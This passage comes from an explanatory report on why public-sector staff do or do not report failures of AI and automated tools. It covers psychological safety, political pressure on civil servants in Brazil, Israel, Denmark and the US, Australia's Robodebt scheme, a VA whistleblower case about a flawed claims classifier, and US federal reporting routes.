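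The researchers measured psychological safety among 89 of the 127 staff on a seven-point scale. Senior doctors scored highest, at 5.68, and the therapists who deliver radiation lowest, at 3.56. Yet doctors filed the fewest reports. Therapists filed an average of 1.35 each in the previous year, and the physicists and dose planners, who also felt relatively unsafe, filed 1.78.

In interviews with 24 staff, some said typing was less frightening than talking. One therapist said that "even if you put your name on it, it feels safer" than standing in front of a committee. A nurse said staff used the form when they felt nobody was hearing them. Doctors needed the form less, and one said he or she would take a big issue straight to the manager.

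These figures compare professions, which differ in more than how safe people feel. Therapists and physicists handle the treatment directly, so they may see more errors. The figures don't show that a frightened therapist files more reports than a confident one. The researchers also had to leave out 74 of the year's 203 reports, which were anonymous, because they couldn't tell which profession had sent them. Those reports might well have come from the people who felt least safe.

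Edmondson's hospitals also collected confidential written reports, and staff in units with poorly rated managers still seem to have volunteered fewer errors. A reporting form therefore doesn't cancel out the effect of a punitive manager. But it can help people who would never raise a problem face to face, particularly if they know a committee will read what they write. So in a benefits office, low psychological safety is a good reason to expect few spoken complaints about the AI tool, but a weaker reason to expect few written ones.

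### Workers who see harmful AI output

Writer, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses, surveyed 2,400 executives and employees in the UK. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting this internally because they feared retaliation. If that fear was equally common among employees who had and hadn't seen such output, about one employee in twelve had seen it and was afraid to report it.

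Writer has a commercial interest in the subject, because companies that worry about uncontrolled AI are possible customers. Despite the headline, some of the employees who felt unsafe may have reported the problem anyway, and others who felt safe may not have bothered.

The survey also found that 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. HRreview presents this as a gap between leaders and staff, but the two figures conflict less than they appear to. If seven in ten employees feel safe, an executive who says that employees are generally comfortable isn't exactly wrong, but may still be badly informed about the other three, who could include the people using the worst tool.

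Two of the survey's other findings suggest why AI errors may be harder to report than ordinary ones. 16% of employees admitted using AI tools that their employer had banned, and more than a third had put confidential information into public AI tools. Employees in either group can't easily report a bad answer without revealing their own misuse, much like the VA clinicians who may face penalties for inappropriate use. Writer also warned that employees may keep quiet so as not to seem hostile to innovation. In an office where managers praise staff for using AI, people who might otherwise be seen as complainers could easily be seen as unable to use the new tool.

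### What a supervisor can do

Supervisors can at least stop frightening their staff. In LSE Business Review, Kiewitz and colleagues summarize their 2016 research, which found that employees whose supervisors ridicule and berate them become afraid and withhold information to protect themselves. Those who stayed silent also perceived more abuse a year later. Employees who considered themselves assertive were less affected, but the researchers doubted that assertiveness training would solve the problem.

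Supervisors can also help by being open to bad news. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*, which summarizes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, reports that people who feel powerless at work tend to keep quiet, but less so if they consider their supervisor open to input. The nurse managers in Edmondson's open units showed this openness by discussing their own mistakes. A team leader could do the same by starting a meeting with an AI error she nearly missed.

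She can also make reporting part of the job. Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety was higher where people were clear about their roles, with a correlation of .63 for individuals and .51 for groups. This doesn't prove that clearer roles make people feel safer, but telling staff that they are expected to report the tool's errors takes little effort. It lets a caseworker speak up as part of the job rather than as someone being difficult. If the team leader names one person to collect the errors, that person has a recognized role when talking to the technicians, who may then be less likely to ignore the reports.

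The team leader should ask "What did the tool get wrong this week?" rather than "Any problems with the tool?", which invites the answer "no". By asking the first question, she assumes there were errors, and staff only have to give an example. She should accept "three in about 60, I think" without demanding proof. Some staff will still prefer to write to her privately, especially if her own boss attends the meetings.

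Then she has to tell people what happened to their reports. If the supplier can't fix the income field before August, she can say so and have staff check every claim with back pay by hand until then. The answer is disappointing, but it shows that the report had an effect. A deadline may also help. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) describes an experiment on software projects that found signs that people are more willing to report a defect when managers stress how little time is left to correct it. A team leader could therefore ask staff to report errors before the tool goes to the next three offices.

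None of this gives the team leader control over what happens above her. She may welcome a caseworker's report and pass it on, and a department head who has promised the minister savings may then move the caseworker to another office. A safe team can even make this more likely, if it leads someone to sign a complaint she would otherwise have kept to herself. The team leader should say beforehand who will see a report and whether it will be anonymous, and she shouldn't promise protection she can't provide. She also has to judge whether telling her own boss is safe and whether it will do any good.

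## Getting a report past political leaders

If the team leader passes on the caseworker's report about back pay, it may reach a department head who owes his job to the minister, and the minister may already have announced how much money the tool will save. Political pressure probably reduces what civil servants report to department heads like this one. The strongest evidence comes from agencies whose leaders were hostile to the agency's work, and it is about policy rather than AI. Where political pressure is milder, civil servants still raise concerns, but some tone down what they put in writing.

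Researchers in this field usually study whether officials will resist a harmful policy. Reporting a faulty tool is normally less confrontational, because a minister who wants the tool to save money has a reason to hear that it isn't doing so. The research applies better when leaders have associated themselves so closely with a tool that criticizing it sounds like criticizing them.

### Silence in Brazil's environmental agencies

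Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in 2019 on a promise to dismantle environmental policies so that agribusiness could expand. His government then put soldiers and people from agribusiness in charge of career environmental staff. *(Mis)Led by an Outsider* (Story, Lotta and Tavares, 2023) describes what followed, using interviews with 25 of those staff and a survey of 255.

Many of the interviewees were used to speaking out. Twenty had been active in environmental movements before joining the civil service, and 23 had openly resisted earlier governments, for example by signing manifestos or giving information to the press. They said that under Bolsonaro's appointees, managers stopped inviting them to meetings and took down office walls to watch staff all day. Managers also banned a computer system that recorded every decision staff made, which let them overrule decisions without leaving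 a formal trace. In May 2020 the ministry prohibited employees from giving interviews, publishing articles or posting on their own social media profiles.

Some interviewees said they kept quiet to protect themselves. One thought about telling the union that leaders were breaking the law but feared retaliation, and added, "I don't say anything by email anymore". Others had given up. One said, "My initial revolt is turning into apathy," and stayed in the job only out of commitment to the environment.

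These officials had tenure and had won their posts in competitive exams, so in theory they were hard to dismiss. One of them told the researchers he still feared losing his job. He later reported that his manager had given him no duties, desk or chair for two years, and then had him dismissed for not working.

An analyst could take a complaint about a manager to the human resources department, the ethics committee or internal affairs, but political appointees ran all three. Managers and the head of human resources, also appointees, could transfer analysts without their consent, and the ministry had more than 350 offices across a very large country. An analyst who complained about an appointee would therefore have had to trust other appointees to handle the complaint and not to order a transfer in response.

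### What the Brazilian survey measured

In the survey, staff at the ministry's headquarters rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements about their supervisor, their work and their own silence. Supervisors counted as outsiders if staff thought they had little in common with the organization, regardless of where they had come from.

Each extra point on the outsider scale went with 0.23 points more defensive silence. Abusive supervision, meaning that a supervisor was rude or hostile, or spoke badly of the person to others, accounts for a little under a third of that link. Each extra point on the outsider scale went with 0.21 points more abuse, and each extra point of abuse with 0.33 points more defensive silence, so abuse accounts for 0.21 × 0.33 ≈ 0.07 of the 0.23 points.

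The total link was smaller for acquiescent silence, at 0.17. The researchers expected it to operate through a feeling of detachment from work, which again explained a little under a third of it (0.14 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05).

These effects are modest for such an extreme case. Together with age, gender and race, the outsider rating explained only 6% of the variation in defensive silence. The average scores were 2.57 for defensive silence and 2.44 for acquiescent silence, both below the midpoint of 3, so respondents on average slightly disagreed that they were holding back. The interviews suggest more silence than this. The most frightened staff may have avoided the survey, as Story and colleagues point out, or the interviewees may have worked in unusually bad offices.

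A survey taken once also can't show what caused what. An analyst might keep quiet because she has lost interest in her job, and rate her boss as an abusive outsider because she is unhappy. Respondents rated their boss and their own silence in the same sitting, so a bad mood could raise both scores. Because the interviewees passed the survey link to colleagues informally, nobody knows how many people received it.

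The survey also can't show that staff spoke up first and fell silent later. That finding rests on what people remembered in the interviews. In *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta report a similar pattern from more than 100 interviews with Brazilian officials. Bolsonaro met resistance at first and overcame it by changing his methods. Lotta worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent, but the Brazilian officials study drew on many more people.

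### Civil servants who say they would speak up

In a survey from mid-2017, about a year and a half before Bolsonaro took office, most Brazilian civil servants said they would speak up against a harmful policy. The president was then Michel Temer, whose approval rating fell as low as 3%. Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, asked about 1,700 civil servants to imagine that management insisted on a policy they were convinced could seriously harm society. 64.3% said they would often or always try to convince management to stop the policy, and 33.7% said they would often or always quit rather than carry it out. About three in ten said they would privately tell outside groups or the media. Only 7.5% said they would rarely or never respond in any of these ways or by trying to sabotage the policy.

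The Ministry of Environment was one of the 14 institutions in that survey, and its staff had much the same job protection then as later. Bolsonaro's appointees may explain the difference between the two studies, but the different questions may also explain it. The later survey asked staff what they did at work, while the earlier one asked what they would do in an imagined case, where a brave answer carried no risk. Also, only 15% of the staff Schuster and colleagues invited responded, and people willing to answer questions about bad government may be more outspoken than their colleagues.

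Israeli civil servants expected to speak up less even before much had happened to them. In early 2023, a new government announced plans to curb the Supreme Court and replace ministries' career legal advisers with political appointees. About six weeks later, Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues began surveying 394 middle-ranking and senior civil servants for *Career Civil Servants’ Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding*. The researchers asked them how much they expected to voice their views about their unit's work over the next five years, compared with the past.

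About 60% of officials expected no change in how much they would speak up. Those who saw a more serious threat to democracy were less likely than the others to expect to speak up more (17% compared with 28%) and more likely to say they would take a similar job outside government (36% compared with 20%). Many officials supported the plans, and one complained that colleagues obstructed ministers with "tricks" and leaks. So the same government might discourage some officials from speaking up and encourage others.

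Dutch civil servants seem to react differently. In *Political Polarization and Bureaucratic Dissent*, Herms found that those strongly committed to democratic norms were more willing to dissent from unethical or undesirable political instructions, especially if they saw a threat to democracy. The Netherlands is polarized but has a stable democracy, and its officials may still expect their objections to be heard.

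### Reports that lose their sting

A report can reach political leaders and still leave out what they need to know. Denmark's career civil servants often give ministers tactical political advice as well as professional advice, a practice researchers call functional politicization. *Balancing Neutral and Responsive Competences in the Context of Functional Politicization* (2026) describes a survey of 901 senior managers in Danish central, regional and local government. Those who did more of this political work were more likely to alter or leave out professional input when they felt political pressure. But the study found no evidence that they were less willing to voice concerns to their superiors.

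The two findings are compatible. In the benefits office, "the tool counts back pay as income and cuts people's rent support" could become "some claims with irregular income may benefit from manual review". The department head who wrote the second sentence could honestly say that he had raised the problem, while the minister who read it might honestly say that nobody had told her the tool was cutting people's rent support. Researchers who ask managers only whether they speak up will miss this kind of softening.

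An earlier survey, *Speaking truth to power* (Niklasson, Christiansen and Öhberg, 2019), asked ministry staff in Denmark and Sweden how they would respond to a legal proposal that they believed would severely harm the country. Political advisers, whom ministers appoint for their politics, were more likely than civil servants to object internally, and neither group was keen to take objections outside the ministry. Perhaps an adviser can bring bad news more easily because the minister doesn't suspect her of wanting the policy to fail. A department head worried about how an AI failure will sound might do well to tell the adviser first, as long as he also keeps a written copy of the original report.

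### Why some officials keep speaking

How long staff work under hostile leaders seems to matter. In Brazil, staff learned over time that protest achieved little, and Bolsonaro's government found better ways to get around them. Schuster and colleagues suggest that agencies also change because outspoken people leave. In their survey, 79% of those prepared to quit would also speak up, compared with 56% of the rest.

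But departures alone can't explain why an agency goes silent. If everyone prepared to quit had done so, the share of staff who said they would object would have fallen from about 64% to 56%, still a majority. For an agency to go quiet, those who stay also have to change their behavior, as the Brazilian environmental staff did.

Tenure gives officials only limited protection when they speak up. Schuster and colleagues found that officials who thought they could easily lose their jobs were less willing to sabotage a harmful policy, but fear of dismissal had no significant link with willingness to speak up. The Brazilian appointees could punish people in many other ways, such as giving someone no work or no chair. Tenure doesn't protect the parts of a job that make people want to keep it, though it may still be necessary because a dismissed official can't report anything from inside.

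Support from other people looks more promising. Mariana Costa Silveira, a Brazilian public administration researcher, and five colleagues ran an experiment in 2023, the year after Bolsonaro lost office. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2,481 federal civil servants considered imaginary agencies that offered different support to someone facing an undemocratic order. Support from colleagues and professional associations made participants more willing to resist openly, as did credible ways to complain. Participants were less willing to resist in secret when colleagues disagreed with them.

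Fewer than 1% of the 296,048 people invited finished the survey. The researchers varied the agencies at random, so comparing them is still informative about those who answered, though perhaps not about everyone else. Interviews with 82 Brazilian and 79 US civil servants fit the same pattern. In *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, Kucinskas and Silveira list supportive professional cultures among the conditions that enable officials to act on principle at personal risk. Herms also found that psychological safety leads Dutch officials to speak up more within their organizations, so a team leader's efforts to make reporting safe may still help when the threat comes from far above her.

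People also need some hope that speaking will work. The Israeli officials who saw a threat to democracy expected promotions to depend less on merit and their units to lose influence over policy. When Alon-Barkat and colleagues controlled for those two expectations, seeing a threat was no longer associated with speaking less. An official who thinks the minister won't read her advice has little reason to write it, even if nobody would punish her. This fits Sherf and colleagues' finding that whether people speak depends more on perceived impact than on safety.

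### Fear among US federal staff

The evidence from US agencies since January 2025 is mostly about reasons for staff to keep quiet. Baehler (2026), in *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in*, reports that 322,000 federal workers left in 2025 and 102,000 joined, a net loss of roughly 10% of the civilian workforce. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress that any federal bureaucrat who resisted his changes would lose their job immediately. The administration also took collective bargaining rights away from about one million workers, which weakened a kind of support that the Brazilian participants valued.

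The Justice Department put one of its lawyers, Erez Reuveni, on leave and then fired him after he told a judge he was frustrated that he couldn't get vital information about his own case. Attorney General Pam Bondi said he had not argued zealously enough for the government. Lawyers do have a duty to argue for their client, but they must also be honest with the court. The firing came close to punishing Reuveni for admitting a problem, and his colleagues could easily conclude that it was dangerous to be honest.

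A new job category may expose more people to that kind of choice. Officials expect to move about 50,000 policy-related posts into Schedule Policy/Career, where staff lose most of their protection against dismissal. Under the executive order behind it, these staff need not support the president politically, but they can be dismissed for failing to "faithfully implement administration policies". Baehler considers the distinction unclear. If the administration's policy is to adopt AI quickly, an analyst in such a post might wonder whether reporting that a tool should be withdrawn counts as implementing the policy or obstructing it. The government finalized the rules in February 2026 but had not yet moved anyone at that point.

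Federal inspectors general have been weakened, but some still publish critical findings. Trump fired 17 of them in early 2025 and left many of the posts empty for months. The Treasury's inspector general later found that the IRS had improperly dismissed nearly all of the 7,300 probationary employees it fired that February. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general published its criticism of the department's chatbots in 2026, while the White House was urging agencies to adopt AI.

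For years, the government's personnel office (OPM) has asked federal employees in an annual survey whether they can disclose a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal. The answers could show whether staff have become more afraid to report problems, but OPM cancelled the 2025 survey, so there is no official figure for the year of the mass departures. The question is also only a rough guide to whether staff would report AI failures, because a tool can be wrong every day without breaking a law, and an employee who feels safe reporting a crime may not feel safe reporting that a chatbot works poorly.

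Some staff also feared that AI would be used against them. In *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025), Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's DOGE team planned to use AI to monitor staff for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. Reuters did not name its sources. The EPA denied that it was using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, and said it was looking at AI to run the agency more efficiently.

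A rumor like that can silence people whether or not it is true. The Brazilian official who stopped using email had no proof that anyone was reading it. This is a particular problem for reporting AI failures, because a useful report needs details such as the input, the output and the time. An employee who is afraid to write those down might still mention the problem in conversation, but a technician can do little with a vague description.

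### How Robodebt survived its warnings

Australian officials warned in writing about the Robodebt scheme, but the government went ahead with it. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare payments. Robodebt was a simple automated rule that didn't learn from data, so it was not AI in the usual modern sense, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government keeping a faulty automated system in use. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, traced the warnings in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

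The rule divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate the income for each fortnight. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, her yearly income was 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, and the rule put her income at A$1,000 for every fortnight. Even if she had correctly reported no income while she was out of work and claiming benefits, the system would count A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income and demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

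Officials spotted the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, wanted to use averaging. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. In late 2014, its lawyers warned that debts calculated this way might not comply with the law, which generally based payments on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight.

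That warning reached a minister. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, in a briefing that the proposal would need a change in the law. A few weeks later, the version that went to the cabinet stated that it needed no new legislation. Holmes found that Morrison knew the plan still involved averaging, failed to ask why it no longer needed a change in the law, and so allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected her findings.

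Morrison, the minister, had publicly called for a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the scheme was expected to save more than A$1 billion. Officials had a clear political incentive not to insist on the legal problem, because doing so would have denied him savings he wanted.

In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a frontline compliance officer in the Department of Human Services, wrote to its head, Kathryn Campbell. Taylor warned that the new process was producing debts people didn't owe, because staff no longer made the checks they used to make. The scheme continued. Holmes found that Campbell did "nothing of substance" when she came across information that pointed to the scheme's illegality.

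Two more warnings came from outside the departments. In March 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals decided that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped one claimant and set no public precedent. In August 2018, a law firm hired by the Department of Social Services advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version and kept using averaging for another 15 months. The government stopped in November 2019, when it was about to lose a claimant's case in the Federal Court.

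Unlike in the Brazilian case, nobody had to fill the departments with outsiders to keep Robodebt going. Career officials, including Campbell, ran them. The promise of savings seems to have been enough to make senior people uninterested in whether the savings were legal.

Better protection for whistleblowers probably wouldn't have stopped the scheme either. The lawyers had the right expertise and gave their advice through the proper channel before any claimant received a demand. Taylor was willing to sign her name. Their warnings went no further than people who had the power to act but would have had to tell someone more senior that the scheme couldn't go on. An agency can therefore have staff who speak freely and still run a harmful system for years. If it ignores them for long enough, they may decide that speaking up is useless and stop doing it.

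### Warnings before the Minab school strike

Leaders may have ignored warnings in a more recent case that does involve AI, though its role is disputed. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

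Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so it is too early to call the strike an AI failure. If the intelligence was out of date, people could have made the same mistake without any software.

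The speed of the campaign would have made any warning harder to use. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, although planners may have chosen many of them well in advance. A caseworker's report about back pay can wait a few days and still prevent most of the harm, but a warning about a target can prevent harm only if it reaches someone who can stop the strike in time and who is willing to delay the campaign while somebody checks.

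## Taking a report outside a public agency

A warning that stops with senior officials, as the Robodebt warnings did, can still reach people outside the agency. US federal employees can take a warning to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, Congress or a reporter. If their agency punishes them for it, they can go to an appeals board and then to court. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled on such a case, brought by a technologist who had tested an AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and concluded that it was making veterans wait longer.

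### A tool that seemed to slow claims down

The technologist joined VA in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, a temporary post for people with technical skills. His job was to help shorten the wait for decisions on disability benefits. VA had an AI tool for this, the Claims Attributes API, and expected it to take three to five days off each decision and save $1.5 million in labor costs. The tool used a classifier to predict which category a veteran's claim belonged to.

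The fellow found that the tool's predictions were often wrong, according to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026), which summarizes the court's ruling. In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the tool's claimed benefits "were not tethered to the truth". A larger analysis, of 716,000 claims, suggested that the tool delayed claims by five days on average and complicated ones by nine weeks.

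In April the fellow published a blog post about the problems, with VA's approval. VA then repackaged the tool as a new version and put it back into use without changing the classifier. In May he went to the chief technology officer. By July VA had withdrawn the tool because its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. VA removed him on July 7, 2021, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

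In explaining why it withdrew the tool, VA accepted that the tool probably didn't save time, which was VA's purpose in adopting it. VA didn't accept the fellow's allegation that the tool added five days. Chance is unlikely to explain a five-day difference across 716,000 claims, but the claims that went through the tool may have been slower for some other reason.

The fellow's reports worked in one sense, since VA withdrew the tool about four months after his first warning, but they didn't protect his job.

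### Where a federal employee can go

| Route | Who can use it | What it can force | Protection it offers | Who can remove its head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Anyone | Access to the agency's records; documents from outsiders | Must keep an employee's name confidential unless revealing it is unavoidable | The president, who must give Congress 30 days' notice |
| Office of Special Counsel | Most current and former federal employees, and applicants | An investigation by the agency, with a written report | Normally needs consent to reveal a name; can ask the Board to pause a punishment | The president, by law only for cause |
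| Merit Systems Protection Board | Employees alleging retaliation, usually after going to the Special Counsel | Reinstatement and back pay | Can reverse a punishment | The president, by law only for cause |
| Federal appeals courts | Employees who lose at the Board | A new decision by the Board | Can correct the Board's reading of the law | Nobody, short of impeachment by Congress |
| Congress | Anyone | Testimony and documents, if a committee issues a subpoena | The law protects employees who inform Congress, but members don't have to keep names secret | Its own members |
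| Press | Anyone | Nothing | A reporter's promise, plus legal protection if no law forbids the disclosure | The owner |

The main protection for most of these routes is the Whistleblower Protection Act, which bars an agency from punishing an employee for disclosing something she reasonably believes to be a breach of a law or rule, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Telling a supervisor counts as a disclosure, so an employee can have legal protection before she goes outside the agency. She can also be mistaken and keep the protection, as long as her belief was reasonable.

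None of the categories on that list is specifically for software that doesn't work, so a caseworker reporting a faulty AI tool has to show that the fault, or what managers did about it, fits one of them.

The act also leaves some people out. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces have separate rules. So do contractors' employees, who take complaints of retaliation to the agency's inspector general and may later sue. That matters for AI because contractors build many of the government's AI tools. The act doesn't cover posts that the government exempts from ordinary hiring rules because they involve making policy, so staff whom officials plan to move into Schedule Policy/Career could lose the act's protection.

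### Inspectors general

An inspector general can examine a faulty tool without anyone first proving retaliation. The VA inspector general's office (VA OIG), which reviewed the department's chatbots, has also examined automated benefits decisions. Its *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers claims from the families of veterans who died because of their service. About 8,000 automated decisions or letters left out findings in the claimant's favor and summarized the evidence incompletely, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Claimants need those findings when deciding whether to appeal, because they show which points VA has already accepted.

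VA's own quality staff agreed with VA OIG about the errors it identified. Inspectors can get such an admission because they can see the files, which a reporter or a claimant's lawyer usually can't. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and changes can take a long time. In September 2023, VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* criticized Automated Decision Support, a system that gathers evidence for claims processors. VA OIG signed off on VA's progress more than two years later.

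Presidents can also replace inspectors general. VA's inspector general, Michael Missal, was one of the 17 Trump fired in early 2025. A federal judge later ruled that the firings were illegal because Trump hadn't given Congress the required notice, but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Missal's old office has kept publishing critical reports, but outsiders can't see which inquiries it might have opened under him.

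### The Office of Special Counsel

The Office of Special Counsel is a small independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees and receives their disclosures of wrongdoing. It doesn't investigate the disclosures itself. If it finds a "substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing, it sends the disclosure to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back. The Special Counsel then sends the report to the president and Congress, with a judgment on whether the findings seem reasonable.

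The agency therefore investigates itself, knowing that others will read the result. This can work. In May 2026, the office announced in *Whistleblower Disclosure Leads to Improvements in VA Refund Process* (2026) that it had notified the president and Congress of VA's investigation into a whistleblower's allegations. It credited the disclosure with improvements that would benefit hundreds of thousands of veterans.

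In fiscal 2025, the office received 2,535 disclosures and referred only 27 for investigation, or about one in 94, according to office figures cited by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

Political pressure could explain why the share is so low, but so could more ordinary causes. In a year of mass dismissals, many employees may have written in about losing their jobs or about policies they opposed, neither of which is necessarily wrongdoing under the act. Some may have reported the same problem. If forty people did so, that would count as forty disclosures but lead to at most one referral. The office may also have had too few staff to review every disclosure, or may have referred some after the year ended. Any of these could make disclosures rise while referrals fall. Yearly figures on why the office closed disclosures, and how many were still waiting, would help show which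 explanations apply.

The figure also doesn't mean that a well-documented report has a one-in-94 chance of being referred. The office's decision not to refer a report doesn't end the employee's protection.

However, there are good reasons to worry about the office's independence. By law, a president can remove the Special Counsel only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025, Trump fired Hampton Dellinger without citing any of these. Dellinger sued, but dropped the case after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued. For a few weeks that spring, the acting Special Counsel was Doug Collins, who was also the secretary of veterans affairs, so a VA employee who wanted to report something embarrassing to the department would have had to send it to an office run by the department's own head.

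### The Board and the courts

An employee who says she suffered retaliation usually goes to the Special Counsel first. If the office doesn't help, she can take her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, and then to a federal appeals court. The former VA employee in the Federal Circuit's *Sanicola v. DVA* (2026) followed this route, appealing to the Board after the Special Counsel closed her complaint without finding reprisal.

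At the Board she first has to establish jurisdiction, the Board's power to hear her case, by plausibly alleging that she disclosed something the act covers and that this contributed to her punishment. If she later proves both, the agency can still win by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway. The Justice Department won this way against an employee who had made protected disclosures, in a case summarized in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report for September 5, 2025*.

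In February 2025, Trump fired Cathy Harris, one of the three members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, although the law allows removal only for cause. As a result, for several months the Board lacked the two members it needs to decide appeals, until James Woodruff joined in October. Meanwhile, appeals rose sharply, according to the Board's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026). An appeals court in Washington sided with Trump on the firing that December. Harris asked the Supreme Court to take her case, and three former Board officials supported her request (Eisenmann, Limon and Parks, 2026).

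In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) ruled that the attorney general could fire immigration judges at will, and that agencies may challenge the Board's jurisdiction on constitutional grounds. Government Executive's *MSPB relinquishes jurisdiction over some federal worker appeals* (2026) says the decision upended decades of precedent. Other agencies can now try the same argument, although the case was about dismissal powers rather than whistleblowing, and an immigration judge has far more authority than a claims processor.

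### When a failing tool is gross mismanagement

The Board dismissed the VA fellow's appeal for lack of jurisdiction, so it never considered whether VA had retaliated against him. On September 22, 2026, more than five years after his removal, the Federal Circuit reversed that decision (No. 25-1114), holding that he had sufficiently alleged gross mismanagement.

Gross mismanagement usually means an action, or a failure to act, that creates a substantial risk of serious harm to an agency's ability to do its job. The standard is stricter when an employee objects to a lawful policy, because the agency's error must be so serious that it is "not debatable among reasonable people". Without that requirement, an employee who merely disagreed with a policy could claim to be a whistleblower.

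A tool's failure can meet this test even if nobody breaks a law, loses money or gets hurt. The agency only has to make a clear mistake that puts its own work at serious risk. VA processes more than 1.5 million claims a year. If a tool handled all of them and delayed each by five days, veterans would wait an extra 7.5 million days in total, or about 20,000 years.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether VA should have tried the classifier, but it is harder to defend putting it back to work on real claims after an employee had shown that it was doing badly. The court thought this could plausibly be an error beyond reasonable debate, and Santiago quotes the court's description of the fellow's disclosures as "detailed and facially well-supported".

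Most people who notice an AI failure won't have evidence like that. A caseworker who has seen the benefits tool misread back pay "three times in about 60 claims" might convince her team leader, but she would struggle to show an error beyond debate. Weaker allegations can fail at this stage. In *Yomi v. MSPB* (2025), an employee complained about statements his supervisors made, and the administrative judge found that the statements could not amount to gross mismanagement.

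One member of the court agreed with the result but wrote separately to caution that it should not discourage experiments to reduce VA's backlog. The worry is fair, because officials who thought every failed pilot could end in a whistleblower case might stop running pilots, or stop measuring whether they worked. But the same member also wrote that VA "appears to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts" to raise concerns. An agency can avoid a case like the fellow's by testing a tool, listening to whoever finds a problem and fixing it before the relaunch.

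The ruling is about jurisdiction and allegations, and doesn't establish that the fellow's analysis was right or that VA removed him because of it. No court has found that political pressure played a part. Ordinary embarrassment or a dislike of being contradicted could explain everything in the case.

VA can still argue that it would have ended the fellow's contract anyway. Judges typically weigh the strength of the agency's reasons, the officials' motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who hadn't blown the whistle. His "Fully Successful" rating makes poor performance an unconvincing reason. The timing is ambiguous, because either an angry official or a manager who thought the project was over might have wanted him gone as the tool was being withdrawn.

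### Complaints to Congress about VA's current tools

Doubts about VA's newer claims technology became public in 2026, partly through Congress. Most concern Automated Decision Support, a different tool from the one the fellow tested. Automated Decision Support searches a veteran's records, checks details such as dates of service, and gives the claims processor a summary. VA says a person makes every decision.

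Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) describes a House hearing in April at which Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, said the average claim now took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025. She also said accuracy was over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy, a Democrat, replied that only 83.31% of claims were correct.

These two figures can describe the same work. One claim may cover several issues, such as a bad knee and hearing loss, and Kennedy's figure counts a claim as correct only if VA gets every issue right. If VA decides each issue correctly 94% of the time and errors occur at random, a claim with three issues has about an 83% chance (0.94³) of being entirely correct. VA officials prefer the issue-level figure because it shows them where the errors are, but a veteran might care more that about one claim in six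 contains at least one error.

Neither figure shows that automation made decisions worse. Accuracy for whole claims was lower, around 79%, when the backlog peaked in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*. But Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits at VA OIG, told NOTUS that VA measures accuracy with a limited checklist and that her auditors find a higher error rate. A checklist written for human mistakes might not catch cases where a tool leaves a relevant document out of its summary.

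At another hearing in July, Representative Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, passed on complaints from VA staff. She said automation and AI pilots often produced wrong information, which left examiners feeling more like an "unpaid software tester". A VA technology official, Robert Orifici, answered that the tools "support human decision making; they do not replace it." His answer does not address whether the information is right or how much time staff have to check it.

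Budzinski could put the complaints on record without naming anyone, which is probably the main reason a frightened employee would take this route. But she belonged to the minority party, which can ask questions and generally can't issue a subpoena without majority support. The complaints also reached the hearing secondhand, with no count of how many people had made them.

### Complaints to reporters

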